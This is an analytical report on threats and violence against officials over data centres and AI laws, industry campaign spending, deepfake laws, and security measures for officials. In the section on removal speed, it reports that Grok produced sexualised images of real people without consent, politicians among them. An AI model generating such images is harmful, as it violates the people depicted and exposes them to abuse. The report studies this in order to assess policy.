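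Heatmap's *How Worried Should Data Center Developers Be About Violence?* reports that Gibson voted for the project. Inside Towers' *Data Center Opposition Gets Ugly* says the commission approved it and quotes Gibson's statement of support. In either case, the shots came after the approval, so they could punish Gibson and frighten other officials but could not prevent the decision.

Some people online wanted officials to be frightened. The top comment under the news in a Facebook group opposed to data centres began "Good" and said that officials should fear an armed population. It drew almost 640 likes. A reply to the Heatmap reporter on X called for making "officials scared again". Liking a comment is very different from shooting someone, but an official reading those comments could not tell which of the people who approved might act.

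Two other cases are harder to interpret. In December 2025 Amy Drake, a councillor in St. Joseph County, Indiana, said someone had swatted her family while she was at a meeting about a data centre. The timing suggests a connection but does not show who called or what the caller wanted. In early 2026 police in Troy, Illinois, arrested a man over threats to shoot people connected with a proposed data centre. Inside Towers reports that he threatened city officials or contractors, while Heatmap mentions only the developer's employees.

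The clearest case of threats affecting an official's career is that of Jennifer Zink, the treasurer of Saline Township, Michigan, who resigned in May 2026 during a dispute over a 1.4-gigawatt data centre for OpenAI and Oracle's Stargate project. "I can't take it anymore. The threats," she said. Miami Herald's *Data Center Backlash Turns to Threats and Violence as Anger Spreads* (2026), a reprinted Newsweek report, adds that someone had wished for board members to die of Lyme disease. That wish does not meet the definition of a threat because it does not say that anyone will harm them, but Zink also cited death threats, which do.

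The township board had originally voted against rezoning farmland for the data centre. Construction went ahead after a settlement, and residents who opposed the project then tried to recall board members. Zink's resignation removed an experienced officeholder but did not stop the construction. The harassment therefore changed who serves without producing the policy that the harassers presumably wanted.

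Yannick Veilleux-Lepage of the Royal Military College of Canada, who wrote a study for the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, expects more violence against local officials. He argues that as technology executives hire guards and secure their offices, violence moves to "softer, more accessible targets". Local officials have public addresses and usually no security detail. This is plausible, but some of the shift has a simpler explanation. Councils decide whether a data centre gets built in their area, so opponents would have reason to confront councillors even if executives were unprotected. Executives also remain targets. Prosecutors say a man threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, four days after the Gibson shooting.

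Nobody needed generative AI to shoot at a door or make a hoax call, and accounts of these cases do not mention synthetic media.

### A year of monitoring threats online

The Soufan Center, a nonprofit that studies extremism, used automated searches and manual collection to follow online discussion of data centres from July 2025 to July 2026, mainly on X and Reddit. Its report, *A Year of Monitoring* (2026), describes hundreds of posts and comments with threatening language, a small fraction of the opposition it found. Most people complained about electricity bills, water or strain on the power grid.

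Most direct threats of violence targeted infrastructure. A small minority of posts threatened council members, planning commissions or the companies involved. A threat to burn down a data centre is serious, but it is not usually a threat to an official. Many of the other posts used words like "arson" or "kill" about a vague target such as "a data center", and the researchers judged these to be more rhetorical than credible.

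The monitoring probably missed some of the worst threats. People disguised their meaning with memes, emojis and deliberate misspellings to avoid moderation, which also made their posts harder for researchers to find. A search of X and Reddit cannot find voicemails, letters or remarks in a car park after a meeting. The Center did not publish a percentage or a total for all the posts it collected, so the exact size of the "small fraction" is unknown.

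A small number of threats can still matter if they are concentrated. Suppose local officials are named in only 20 threatening messages a year. Spread across the country, the messages might frighten 20 people a little, but if all of them reach the same five-member board, each member may reasonably wonder whether to stay. An official's risk depends on what happens in their town, which the Center's figures for the whole movement may not reflect.

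The Center found that discussion surged in April 2026 and stayed higher afterwards. The peaks followed particular stories, such as a Kentucky farming family's refusal of $26 million for part of its land and claims that construction of a Meta data centre had polluted drinking water in Georgia. Such peaks are to be expected when many people react to the news. An organised group could also use a viral story, but nothing in the Center's findings suggests a central organiser.

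Clara Broekaert, an analyst at the Center, told Heatmap that threats were increasingly aimed at developers' employees and at politicians who support data centres. But she expected more sabotage rather than "a huge uptick in violence against people".

### Did restrictions follow threats or majorities?

Public opposition is enough to explain most of the new restrictions. In a Gallup poll cited by the Soufan Center, seven in ten Americans opposed the construction of AI data centres in their area. Elected officials can vote against a data centre because of that opposition, even if no one has threatened them.

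The order of events also counts against the idea that the violence of 2026 started the restrictions.

| When | Opposition and restrictions | Attacks and threats |
|---|---|---|
| March–June 2025 | Opponents block or delay about $98 billion in projects | |
| August 2025 | St. Charles, Missouri, bans new data centres for a year | |
| December 2025 | | Amy Drake reports that someone swatted her family |
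| By early April 2026 | Legislators in at least 11 states have introduced temporary bans | Someone shoots at Ron Gibson's home |
| May 2026 | | Jennifer Zink resigns in Saline Township |
| July 2026 | New York establishes the first statewide moratorium on very large data centres | |

The table covers only well-publicised incidents. Broekaert dates the rise in threatening online rhetoric to early 2024, before any of the restrictions listed, so threats could have influenced some early decisions without attracting attention. But the movement was already winning before anyone fired at a councillor's home, since opponents had stopped projects by June 2025.

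Voters made some of the decisions themselves. In Monterey Park, California, residents voted to ban data centres permanently. Threatening a councillor would not have directly changed that result, because councillors had no more votes than anyone else. In Festus, Missouri, voters replaced every incumbent who was up for re-election after the council approved a data centre. That lawful election would have given any council that noticed it a strong reason to be cautious.

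Governors of both parties have also tightened the rules. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, signed a law making large data centres pay the full cost of their power, and several Democratic governors who once courted the industry have proposed new standards or paused incentives. New York presented its moratorium as a way to hold down electricity bills and protect the environment. These reasons match what most people complained about in the Soufan Center's data. Threats against local officials are a much weaker explanation for a governor's decision, particularly since governors have police protection.

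The hardest cases to judge are close votes on local councils, where one frightened member could change the result. Simply comparing councils that received threats with those that did not would be misleading, because threats are more likely where many residents oppose a project. Suppose 100 councils each consider a project that faces strong opposition, and 70 reject it. Another 100 each consider a project that faces weak opposition, and 20 reject it. Forty councils in the first group and ten in the second receive threats, but the threats change no votes. If threatened councils reject projects at the same rate as the rest of their group, 60% of threatened councils reject their project, compared with 40% of the others.

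| | Councils | Rejections | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received threats | 50 | 30 | 60% |
| Did not receive threats | 150 | 60 | 40% |

Councils that received threats reject projects much more often, although the threats had no effect. To test this, researchers would have to compare towns with similar levels of opposition, ideally measured by polls or petitions from before the first threat.

Violence can also hurt the cause of data centre opponents. After the Gibson shooting, the AI Infrastructure Coalition, an industry group, accused opponents of using "increasingly heated and false language" and said such rhetoric had consequences. The Heatmap reporter objected, pointing out that data centres can do real harm to a community. If officials associate ordinary objectors with gunmen, they may take reasonable complaints about noise or water less seriously. There is no good evidence yet that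 this has happened, and the restrictions that followed suggest the shooting did not discredit the movement.

### Laws on advanced AI models

New York's RAISE Act is one of the strongest AI oversight laws in the United States. It requires the largest AI developers to publish a yearly plan for assessing and reducing risks and to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. The state's attorney general can sue companies that make false statements or fail to report. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, a few months after California adopted a similar law.

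The bill's sponsors, Alex Bores in the Assembly and Andrew Gounardes in the state senate, cut the maximum fines they had proposed from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount* attributes the cuts to an effort to match California's law. Industry resistance to the bill may also have contributed. The reduction is the clearest change to the text of an AI law in any of these disputes, and the article does not connect it to threats.

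The federal government also applied pressure. Hochul signed the act eight days after President Trump issued an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws it considered too burdensome. In Utah, the White House pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator, to drop an AI transparency bill. Fiefia kept campaigning on AI safety and won his race for the state senate in June 2026, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*. Presidential pressure can end a politician's career, but it is different from harassment as long as it consists of argument, endorsements and legal challenges.

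None of these accounts mentions threats of violence against sponsors of laws on advanced models, or a sponsor dropping a bill because of them. But the accounts are mainly about money and elections, so a threat could have gone unreported. Sponsors might also keep threats private to avoid encouraging more. The lack of known cases is therefore only weak evidence that sponsors have been safe, but nobody can currently point to a law on advanced models that harassment stopped.

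### What the campaign against Alex Bores achieved

Campaign spending is much better documented. Bores ran in the June 2026 Democratic primary for a congressional seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future, a political group funded mainly by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made him its main target and spent more than $7 million against him. It announced its plan in November 2025, before Hochul had signed the RAISE Act. In an early advertisement, the group argued that state laws like his would create a "chaotic patchwork", according to *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*, an NPR report published by Michigan Public.

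Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on data centres. Because Lasher also supported AI regulation, the result is poor evidence that voters objected to the law.

It is also unclear how much the money hurt Bores. Groups on his side spent heavily too, including $10 million from Public First Action, which had received $20 million from the AI company Anthropic. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, which favours AI safety laws, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits until Leading the Future attacked him and then came within a few thousand votes of winning. Calvin has a reason to say the attack backfired, but NPR also reported before the vote that the advertising seemed mostly to have raised Bores's profile. But he might have done better still if the publicity had not come with millions of dollars of criticism. Lasher already led in one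 poll in mid-May, and some voters may have disliked Bores's past work for Palantir, which makes military software.

The larger aim may have been to influence other politicians. Alyssa Cass, a strategist for Bores, said the industry wanted every member of Congress to see that regulating it would mean "complete political destruction". Molly White, an independent researcher and critic of the technology industry, told NPR that the groups on both sides were sending a message to other candidates. Leading the Future denies that it opposes regulation and says it wants a national framework.

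Here the model by Dal Bó and colleagues fits lawful pressure better than it fits most abuse. The punishment depends on what the politician does, because Leading the Future's stated mission is to oppose certain policies "and those who support that agenda". The threat is also believable, because anyone can look up what the group spent against Bores.

The group cannot punish everyone, though. It had raised more than $100 million by June, enough for about 14 campaigns as expensive as the one against Bores. A member of Congress who only votes for an AI bill has little to fear, but few legislators lead such bills, and each of them could be one of the 14. The spending would probably affect who agrees to be the main sponsor, as threats seem to have done in Representative Cassidy's case.

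### Money, lobbying and party leaders compared with threats

In Congress, lobbying and the choices of party leaders explain more about AI legislation than harassment does. OpenAI, Meta, Google's parent company Alphabet and the chipmaker Nvidia spent a combined $50.9 million on lobbying Congress in 2025. The firms do not all want the same thing, and their spending does not prove that they got what they wanted. But federal AI bills have largely stalled, which suits any company that prefers no new rules. Adam Kovacevich, who leads a technology industry group, told NPR that the main dispute had been over "whether to spend much time on federal AI legislation at all".

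Party leaders can stop a popular bill more easily than harassers can, because a committee chair can simply decline to schedule it. Harassers might have to frighten dozens of legislators, and some would probably resist, as in Indiana. The chair's power over scheduling is enough to explain what happened to the DEFIANCE Act in the House, whatever the chair's motive.

Harassment has more clearly affected individual careers, as Zink's resignation shows. It may matter most in small local governments, where one departure removes a large share of the board and no party leaders can replace the lost votes. The November elections made data centres, which Heatmap called "the new political punching bag", even more prominent. Local officials will probably face more anger over data centres in 2027, and will also have a better electoral reason to vote against them.

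American campaign groups must report much of their spending to the Federal Election Commission, so researchers can add it up, but nobody has to disclose a threatening phone call. The public record therefore makes money look more important relative to intimidation than it is, although this bias would have to be very large to reverse the conclusion for Congress.

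## Do bans and removal rules protect officials from sexual deepfakes?

Laws against sexual deepfakes have helped officials in a few cases, but the evidence that they reduce the number of officials targeted is weak. Preliminary results from eight democracies show fewer fakes of legislators where the law explicitly bans such fakes. On three web forums, however, users did not post fewer sexual deepfakes after Congress passed the main American law. Since May 2026, the newest American rule has required platforms to remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request, but it is too early to judge its effect.

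### Four kinds of law

Lawmakers can make it a crime to create or share a sexual deepfake, let the person depicted sue, require platforms to remove images by a deadline, or ban the tools that make them. The table shows how far the United States and the UK had gone by early December 2026.

| Type of law | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Crime | Publishing, since May 2025; most states have their own laws | Creating, since February 2026; also sharing and threatening to share |
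| Right to sue | The DEFIANCE Act has stalled in the House | Jess Asato is testing existing privacy and data protection law |
| Removal deadline | 48 hours, since 19 May 2026 | 48 hours, under new rules |
| Ban on tools | Minnesota's took effect in August 2026; a court put it on hold in October | Planned |

The federal crime and the American deadline both come from the Take It Down Act. To convict someone, prosecutors must prove that the person published a sexually explicit "digital forgery" of an identifiable adult without that adult's consent. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women*, they must also prove that the content is not a matter of public concern and that the publisher meant to cause harm or did cause it.

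A platform's removal duty starts when the person depicted, or someone acting for them, sends it a signed notice with enough information to find the image and a statement of good faith, according to National Law Review. The platform must then remove the image and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency that enforces this duty, can seek $53,088 for each violation, according to its *TAKE IT DOWN Act enforcement starts now* (2026).

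The British rules go further in that merely creating a sexually explicit deepfake without consent is now a crime, according to *Lowestoft MP speaks alongside other women on deepfake images* (Linnecar, 2026). A law that covers only sharing can leave victims with no case. Stephan describes at least 16 Australian civil servants whose colleague had made fake nudes of them. The police said they could not bring charges because the images were still on his phone and there was no evidence he had distributed them.

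American state laws vary widely. In August 2025, 404 Media's *Almost Every State Has Its Own Deepfakes Law Now* counted Michigan as the 48th state with a deepfake law. But it describes these laws as "either pending or enacted" everywhere except New Mexico and Missouri, so the 48 may include bills that had not passed. Some of the laws also have gaps that leave officials unprotected. Wisconsin's protects only minors, and one Texas law that Stephan examined covers only videos, so it would not apply to a fake nude photograph of a legislator. Michigan's law makes creating a sexual deepfake a crime punishable by up to a year in jail, and a felony if the creator posts the image on a website.

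A right to sue lets victims act without waiting for a prosecutor, but they have to find the culprit and pay a lawyer. Sabrina Javellana, a young city commissioner in Florida, said there were so many fakes that she could not afford to pursue everyone responsible. She left politics, although she was confident she could have won re-election. Italy's prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, sued two men over deepfake videos and had to take time away from her duties to testify.

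Another bill before Congress, the NO FAKES Act, would give everyone a property right in their voice and likeness. Platforms that made no good-faith effort to remove unauthorised fakes could owe up to $750,000 for each one, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026). The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill in June 2026, although several senators wanted changes to protect free speech.

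### Arrests and a closed website

The first person convicted under the Take It Down Act had not singled out officials. James Strahler of Ohio pleaded guilty in April 2026 to publishing digital forgeries, cyberstalking and producing obscene images of child sexual abuse, according to Michigan Public's *Law enforcement is trying to combat abusive AI* (2026). He received a 15-year sentence, 404 Media's *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* reports. That sentence is a poor guide to what someone would get for publishing a fake nude of a senator, because the maximum for a forgery of an adult is two years.

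The next federal cases did involve officials. In May prosecutors in New York charged two men, Cornelius Shannon and Arturo Hernandez, with posting thousands of fake images and videos. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Individuals Arrested for Publishing AI Deepfake Pornography* lists elected officials among the victims. Shannon allegedly posted at least 360 albums showing about 90 women, which drew millions of views. The charges cover posts made since the act became law, so if they are true, the act did not stop either man in its first year, whether or not they knew about it.

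In June American authorities seized the web addresses of CFAKE.com and SOCFAKE.com, sites that had published hundreds of thousands of fake sexual images and videos. The women shown included legislators, heads of state and other government officials. Italian police had alerted the Americans, who shared evidence with France. French police arrested a suspect in Nice. Closing such a site can help hundreds of officials at once, including many who never knew they were on it.

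The operation also shows that the law can sometimes reach such sites, even though, as Stephan points out, operators deliberately host them in countries that tolerate them. Three countries cooperated in this case, and both addresses ended in .com, which an American company runs, so they were probably easier to seize. An operator who chose a different kind of address and a less cooperative country would be safer. Asato wants British law to apply to tools used abroad if they harm people in the UK, but a British court would still need help from foreign authorities to punish someone abroad.

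Laws that require proof of malice are also difficult to apply, because people who share fake nudes can claim they did so out of admiration. The UK originally required prosecutors to prove intent to cause harm but later dropped the requirement. The American law partly avoids the problem by accepting proof of actual harm instead.

### Do explicit bans deter people?

The best evidence of deterrence comes from Shultz, who compared roughly 2,200 members of parliament in eight democracies by searching for their names on about two dozen sites that host deepfakes. Dozens of the members appeared. Gender was by far the strongest predictor, and women were much more likely to appear than men. Age, seniority and migration background made little difference, although the American Sunlight Project had found younger members of Congress more exposed.

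Legislators in countries with explicit laws against sexual deepfakes were "meaningfully less likely to appear". Shultz takes this as a sign that clear prohibitions can deter people, but also calls the apparent effect "mild" in the same article. The results are preliminary, and the early account does not give the size of the difference or name the countries. Shultz planned to publish the full study at the end of 2026.

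The study covers some 2,200 people but effectively compares eight cases, because everyone in a country lives under the same national law. If four of the eight countries had bans and the bans made no difference, at least three of those four would still be among the four countries with the lowest rates about 24 per cent of the time. Because there are only dozens of names in total, a few famous legislators in one country could also change the result.

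Countries with bans may differ in other ways too. If most users of the sites speak English, they will be more interested in American or British politicians than in Estonian ones, whatever the law. Voters in some countries elect more women or follow individual legislators more closely. A ban might also just move the trade to places that a name search cannot reach.

Comparing countries with and without bans could hide a real effect if countries pass bans only once abuse has become common. South Korea, for example, passed some of the world's strictest rules after a surge of fakes of teenage students. Such countries may still have more fakes than countries without bans, even if their laws are working. Following the same legislators before and after a new ban, and comparing them with legislators in countries whose law stayed the same, would help show whether bans work.

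The main evidence against deterrence comes from *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), which tracked activity on three forums from November 2024 to September 2025. The House passed the Take It Down Act on 28 April 2025, and Mr. Deepfakes closed about a week later. Because the two events were so close together, the researchers measured their combined effect.

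The researchers used other pornography sections on the same forums to estimate how active the deepfake sections would have been without the events. For each forum, they found a weighted mix of those other sections whose weekly activity had closely matched the deepfake section's before the events, then used that mix to predict deepfake activity afterwards.

Deepfake activity stayed at or above the predicted level on all three forums, with lasting increases in posts or requests. The researchers found no sign that the sites were removing material. They concluded that users had moved from one site to another instead of stopping.

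The increases may have other causes. Image generators were improving, which would increase the number of deepfakes but not of ordinary pornographic photographs, so the prediction could have been too low. On one forum, the rise began before either event. The study also ended before the first conviction and before the removal duty took effect, so it cannot show what sustained enforcement would do. It is still good evidence that passing a law did not by itself reduce this activity.

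The two studies can both be right, because a ban might deter someone in that country from faking a local member of parliament while the worldwide trade in celebrity fakes keeps growing. Well-known officials may be more exposed to that trade than private citizens. One of the forums allows fakes only of sufficiently famous adults, which excludes most private people but permits fakes of prominent politicians.

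### How quickly images come down

Sexual deepfakes of many members of Congress disappeared soon after the American Sunlight Project alerted their offices in 2024, before any federal law required their removal. The group called this a "disparity of privilege", because a woman without a congressional office would be unlikely to get such a quick response. *GOP Trump loyalists stall House bill on AI-generated rape media* (2026), from YAC News, a partisan outlet that supports stronger laws, includes accounts from survivors who spent months chasing removals. A city commissioner with no staff may be in much the same position as those survivors.

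An experiment on X gives firmer evidence about ordinary removal requests. *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online* (Hindi, 2026) describes how University of Michigan researchers uploaded 50 AI-generated nudes of people who did not exist, then posed as the people depicted. They reported 25 images as copyright infringements, and X removed all of them within 25 hours. They reported the other 25 through X's form for nonconsensual nudity, and X removed none in three weeks.

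The lead researcher, Qiwei Li, concluded that "Legal pressure works; platform goodwill doesn't." This is encouraging for the Take It Down Act, which backs requests to remove nude images with similar legal pressure. But officials can't rely on copyright claims instead, because the copyright in a photograph usually belongs to whoever took it, and a legislator may not own the rights to the portrait used to make the fake.

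Most platforms could at least receive removal requests when the duty began. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, checked 16 apps and platforms between 12 and 19 May. In *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes*, it said it found a way to report fake nudes on all of them except Apple's App Store. Some forms were hard to find, and Bluesky's required an account, so an official who does not use Bluesky might have to join it to get a fake removed.

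A platform can have a reporting form without acting on the reports. The day after the deadline, the FTC sent warning letters to a dozen companies over apparent violations but did not name them, according to a law firm's summary, Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026). In September, the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) still asked victims to report platforms that had missed the deadline. Techdirt's *Hey Platforms* urged companies to include removal requests in their transparency reports. There appear to be no public figures yet on how often platforms meet the 48-hour limit.

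The nearest recent measurement covers Grok and predates the removal duty. In *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) examined about 50,000 public conversations from February and March 2026 in which Grok had produced an image. Even after X's restrictions in January, about 3 per cent of these conversations led to a sexualised image of a real person without consent. Politicians were among the targets, and nearly a quarter of the targets were private individuals. Similar monitoring after 19 May could show how long such images stay online.

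Even platforms that fully comply would sometimes remove fakes too late. Stephan cites fakes of the singer Taylor Swift that drew 27 million views in 19 hours. At least 42 of the 100 cases involving public officials that Stephan collected happened at critical political moments, such as the weeks before an election. If a fake appears on the Sunday before a Tuesday vote, a platform could meet the deadline and still leave it up until election day. The victim also has to find each new copy, because platforms only have a duty to look for identical ones, and a cropped or recoloured version may not count.

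### False claims and satire

A removal rule that protects officials can also help them suppress criticism. If a cartoonist uses AI to portray a minister as the emperor with no clothes, the minister could ask a platform to remove the image as a sexual forgery. If the platform's lawyers think there is a 5 per cent chance that the law covers the image, leaving it up carries an expected penalty of about $2,650, while removing it in good faith carries none.

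Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy researcher at Stanford, told Indicator that this creates a "shoot first, ask questions never" approach. Techdirt adds that the act gives users no right to appeal and has no penalty for bad-faith requests. President Trump told Congress in 2025, "I'm going to use that bill for myself too," complaining that nobody was treated worse online.

Automated detection could add to the mistakes. In the Grok study, an AI model flagged 2,643 conversations, but the researchers counted only about 1,500 after checks that included human annotation. A platform that removed everything the model flagged would have taken down more than a thousand images that the researchers were not looking for, though some might have been unpleasant.

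Pfefferkorn also expects the FTC to go easy on companies close to the administration, particularly X. The FTC (2026) did list X among the 15 companies it reminded of the deadline. But it did not name the companies that received warnings, so outsiders cannot tell whether X was one of them.

Legislators could reduce these risks without abandoning removal. The NO FAKES bill exempts parody and news, among other things, and lets users contest a removal. But NetChoice, an industry group, calls the bill's appeal system unworkable and expects platforms to remove too much. Appeals also take time, so an image that jokes about next week's vote might not be restored until after the vote.

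Courts have been sceptical of broader laws on political fakes. In 2025 a federal judge struck down two California laws against deceptive election deepfakes, one of them on free-speech grounds. Laws limited to sexual images are easier to defend, because a fake nude rarely has anything to do with a politician's record. But these narrower laws do not cover other harmful fakes, such as the picture of Frans Timmermans in handcuffs.

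### Banning the tools

Minnesota tried to prevent people from making sexual deepfakes. Its law bars websites, software developers and others from letting users alter a photograph of an identifiable person to create a realistic image of an intimate body part that the original did not show. Companies face fines of $500,000 for each violation. xAI sued on 27 July 2026, five days before the ban took effect, arguing that it restricted free speech.

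Judge Donovan Frank refused to block Minnesota's anti-nudification app law on 4 September, partly because xAI had waited almost three months to sue. He called the constitutional questions "complex" and left them for later, according to MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026). On 2 October a federal appeals court put the law on hold while the case continues, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026).

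The technology writer Masnick (2026), who condemns nudification apps, considers the law "ridiculously overbroad". Yet it may also be too narrow to stop much of the abuse. In the Grok study, 54 per cent of the conversations that produced a sexualised image involved changing the person's clothes to a sexualised outfit, and 42 per cent involved removing clothes or increasing nudity; some involved both. Many of the outfits would cover the body parts the law mentions. A ban that included bikinis would prohibit more of these images, but also more harmless edits, such as a swimwear shop's advertisement.

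The threat of large fines seemed to influence xAI, which told the court that it would suspend features for users in Minnesota. This is evidence that a ban can change how a large company with a lot to lose behaves. Smaller developers are harder to control. Someone who has downloaded an image model can keep using it after the website that offered it shuts down. *Deepfakes on Demand*, a 2025 study of such models, examined more than 2,000 in detail and found that 96 per cent targeted women. When the model-sharing site Civitai banned 50,000 models used for fake nudes, users moved thousands of them to another site.

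Governments could also target the advertising that brings customers to nudification apps. EU law requires platforms to disclose who paid for an advertisement and who benefits from it. In 2025 the American Sunlight Project and Indicator found thousands of Facebook advertisements for these apps with invented or unverifiable names in those fields. Advertisements aimed at Singapore and Taiwan contained genuine details, most of which pointed to businesses in Southeast Asia. Shultz suggests that the rules in Singapore and Taiwan may be easier to enforce, and wants the EU to make platforms verify advertisers instead of accepting whatever details they enter.

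## Which security, privacy and policing measures protect officials?

Governments have paid for guards, kept officials' home addresses private and prosecuted people who make threats, but there is little evidence that these measures have reduced abuse. The share of American election officials reporting abuse fell from 38 per cent in 2025 to 32 per cent in 2026, but the federal government was withdrawing protection at the time, so better security is unlikely to explain the drop.

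The measures can be sorted by the strength of the evidence for them. The weakest evidence is that a government or office has adopted the measure. Better evidence is that officials who use it say it helps. The strongest is that abuse or its effects fell by more than they would have without it. Effects count separately because a steel door, for example, can keep an attacker out or make an official feel safe enough to stay in the job, even though it can't stop anyone from sending a threat.

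| Measure | Standard met | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Guards and home security for members of Congress | Officials say it helps | The leaders who set up the programme praise it |
| Campaign money for security | Adopted | Federal rule since January 2025 |
| Removing home addresses from public records | Adopted | New laws in several US states |
| Police liaison | Adopted | 80 per cent of election officials planned it for 2026 |
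| Prosecution | Adopted | Prison sentences, but no measured fall in threats |
| Checks before an armed police response | A single favourable case | Police in Indiana did not rush in |
| Staff who screen messages | Adopted | Advisers recommend it to mayors |
| Counterspeech | Abuse fell slightly | An experiment on ordinary Twitter users, not on abuse of officials |

### Guards, alarms and who pays

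Since December 2025, members of the US House of Representatives have been able to claim up to $20,000 a month for guards when they are away from the Capitol. The limit was $5,000 when the programme began that summer, according to Roll Call's *House to boost member security program, launch mobile duress app* (2025). Each member can also claim up to $20,000 in total for home security, including fences, safe rooms and bullet-resistant windows. Members can call for help discreetly through a phone app. The guards would cost about $104 million a year if all 435 members claimed the full amount.

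Roll Call's *House ramps up security offerings heading into August recess* (2025) reports that only 60 per cent of House members were using the home security programme in July 2025, when its limit was still $10,000.

The programme's main supporters are the people who created it. Bryan Steil, the Republican who chairs the Committee on House Administration, said in a committee press release that the money would "go a long way" in letting members work without fearing for their families. His Democratic counterpart, Joe Morelle, said in a statement from the Committee on House Administration Democrats (2025) that members had often had to choose between paying for security and serving constituents. A confidential survey of members who had hired guards would be better evidence than these statements.

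The number of threat cases is a poor measure of whether guards work. The U.S. Capitol Police count rose sharply in 2025, but Congress was spending more on security because threats were rising, and the largest allowance began only in December. Physical attacks are too rare for one year's count to show much. Researchers could instead compare how many public meetings members held before and after hiring guards. This would also test the objection that security distances politicians from voters, since guards may put some constituents off, but some meetings might not happen without them.

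Operation Bridger, a British police scheme that began after Jo Cox's murder in 2016, covers the homes and constituency offices of members of Parliament. It did not prevent David Amess's murder five years later, but that failure does not show how many other attacks it has prevented. In February 2024 the government announced a further £31 million for politicians' security, including a named police contact for elected representatives and candidates.

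US federal candidates and officeholders can also use campaign donations to buy locks, cameras, professional guards and cybersecurity for themselves, their families and their staff, under a rule described in the FEC's *Commission approves regulations regarding use of campaign funds* (2024). They do not have to show that anyone has threatened them, according to the FEC's *Using Campaign Funds to Pay Security Expenses* (2025). The watchdog group CREW supported the idea in *The FEC should allow campaign spending on security with strong guidelines* but worried about misuse. The final rule allows gates and fences only if they are intended solely for security and not to raise the property's value. That intent may be hard to judge, since a new gate can improve security and raise the property's value at the same time.

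The federal rule that lets candidates spend campaign funds on security does not apply to state or local campaigns, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Campaign Finance Policy and Campaign Security*. Even where state law allows similar spending, a councillor who raised $3,000 and spent it on leaflets would have no campaign money left for security cameras.

In a comment on the proposed federal rule, the Brennan Center (2024) reported that lower-income state legislators were considerably less likely than richer colleagues to hire security, subscribe to online security services or move temporarily. Women, especially women of colour, were much more likely than other legislators to change their travel routes and daily routines or take similar precautions, which cost little money but make ordinary life harder.

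### Hiding home addresses

In June 2025 a gunman killed Melissa Hortman, a senior Democrat in the Minnesota House of Representatives, and her husband. Hortman used her home as her campaign address, so the law required officials to publish it, according to FOX 9's *Hortman assassination has legislators feeling exposed, looking for change*. The state then removed legislators' home addresses from the campaign registration details on one of its websites. But anyone could still find them in other documents, according to the Minnesota House's *Legislators’ addresses could be stripped from campaign documents*.

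A 2026 Minnesota law makes street addresses in certain campaign filings nonpublic, protects candidates' immediate families in some cases and requires cities to redact the filings they post, according to League of Minnesota Cities' *Campaign Finance Law Adds New Home Address Privacy Protections*. On some forms, candidates now give a website and an email address instead of a home address. Georgia passed a law in 2025 to hide home addresses in campaign finance reports, after callers swatted several of its officials in December 2023, The Colorado Sun (2025) reported.

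Removing an official's address from only some public sources may do little to stop a harasser from finding it. If the address appears in five sources and a harasser has an independent 50 per cent chance of finding each one, the chance of finding at least one is about 97 per cent. Removing one source lowers it only to 94 per cent, and removing four lowers it to 50 per cent. In practice the sources are not independent, because data brokers copy public records and someone who finds one copy can often find others. Old copies also survive, and neighbours still know where a legislator lives.

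Keeping officials' addresses secret also makes it harder for reporters and voters to check whether a legislator lives in the district or owns a house whose value would rise after a planning vote. Ramachandran and colleagues therefore recommended protecting addresses with exceptions for public accountability. For example, an election office could verify the full address and publish only the district. This would confirm that the legislator lives in the district, but the public still could not check whether the vote would raise the value of the house.

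Penalties for publishing addresses need particular care. In June 2025, Louisiana legislators sent the governor a measure to protect the private information of officials, including the governor. Anyone who ignored a request to remove protected information could already face up to 90 days in prison or a $1,000 fine. If such a penalty applied to journalists, a reporter could risk jail for a story about a politician's second home, even if the story threatened nobody.

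### Police liaison and hoax calls

In the Brennan Center survey of early 2026, 80 per cent of local election officials planned to coordinate with law enforcement before that year's elections. This is evidence that coordination is common, but it does not show whether coordination works. The plans may range from a single phone call to a full rehearsal with the sheriff.

Midthun and Spear advise mayors to agree with the police on which threats to document and to train staff to report them. A record can help an official persuade the council to pay for security, and it may show that several messages came from the same person. But many local officials underreport abuse, especially women and leaders of colour, so good liaison with the police may increase the number of recorded threats even if harassers send no more of them. Many state legislators told Ramachandran and colleagues that they did not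 know of any formal procedure for reporting incidents, and telling them about one would cost very little.

Police preparation helps more directly against swatting. When a hoax call was made about Senator Spencer Deery's home in Indiana, officers already knew he might be a target. If a warning is attached to an address, the dispatcher can phone the official, and officers can look for signs of violence before they force a door. The Deery case illustrates how such preparation can work, but one case is not enough to establish how often it prevents injuries.

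The warning should change how officers approach a house, but they should still go. The gunman who killed Hortman also shot State Senator John Hoffman and his wife. If police assumed that every emergency call from a legislator's address was a hoax, they could arrive too late for a real attack.

### The Election Threats Task Force

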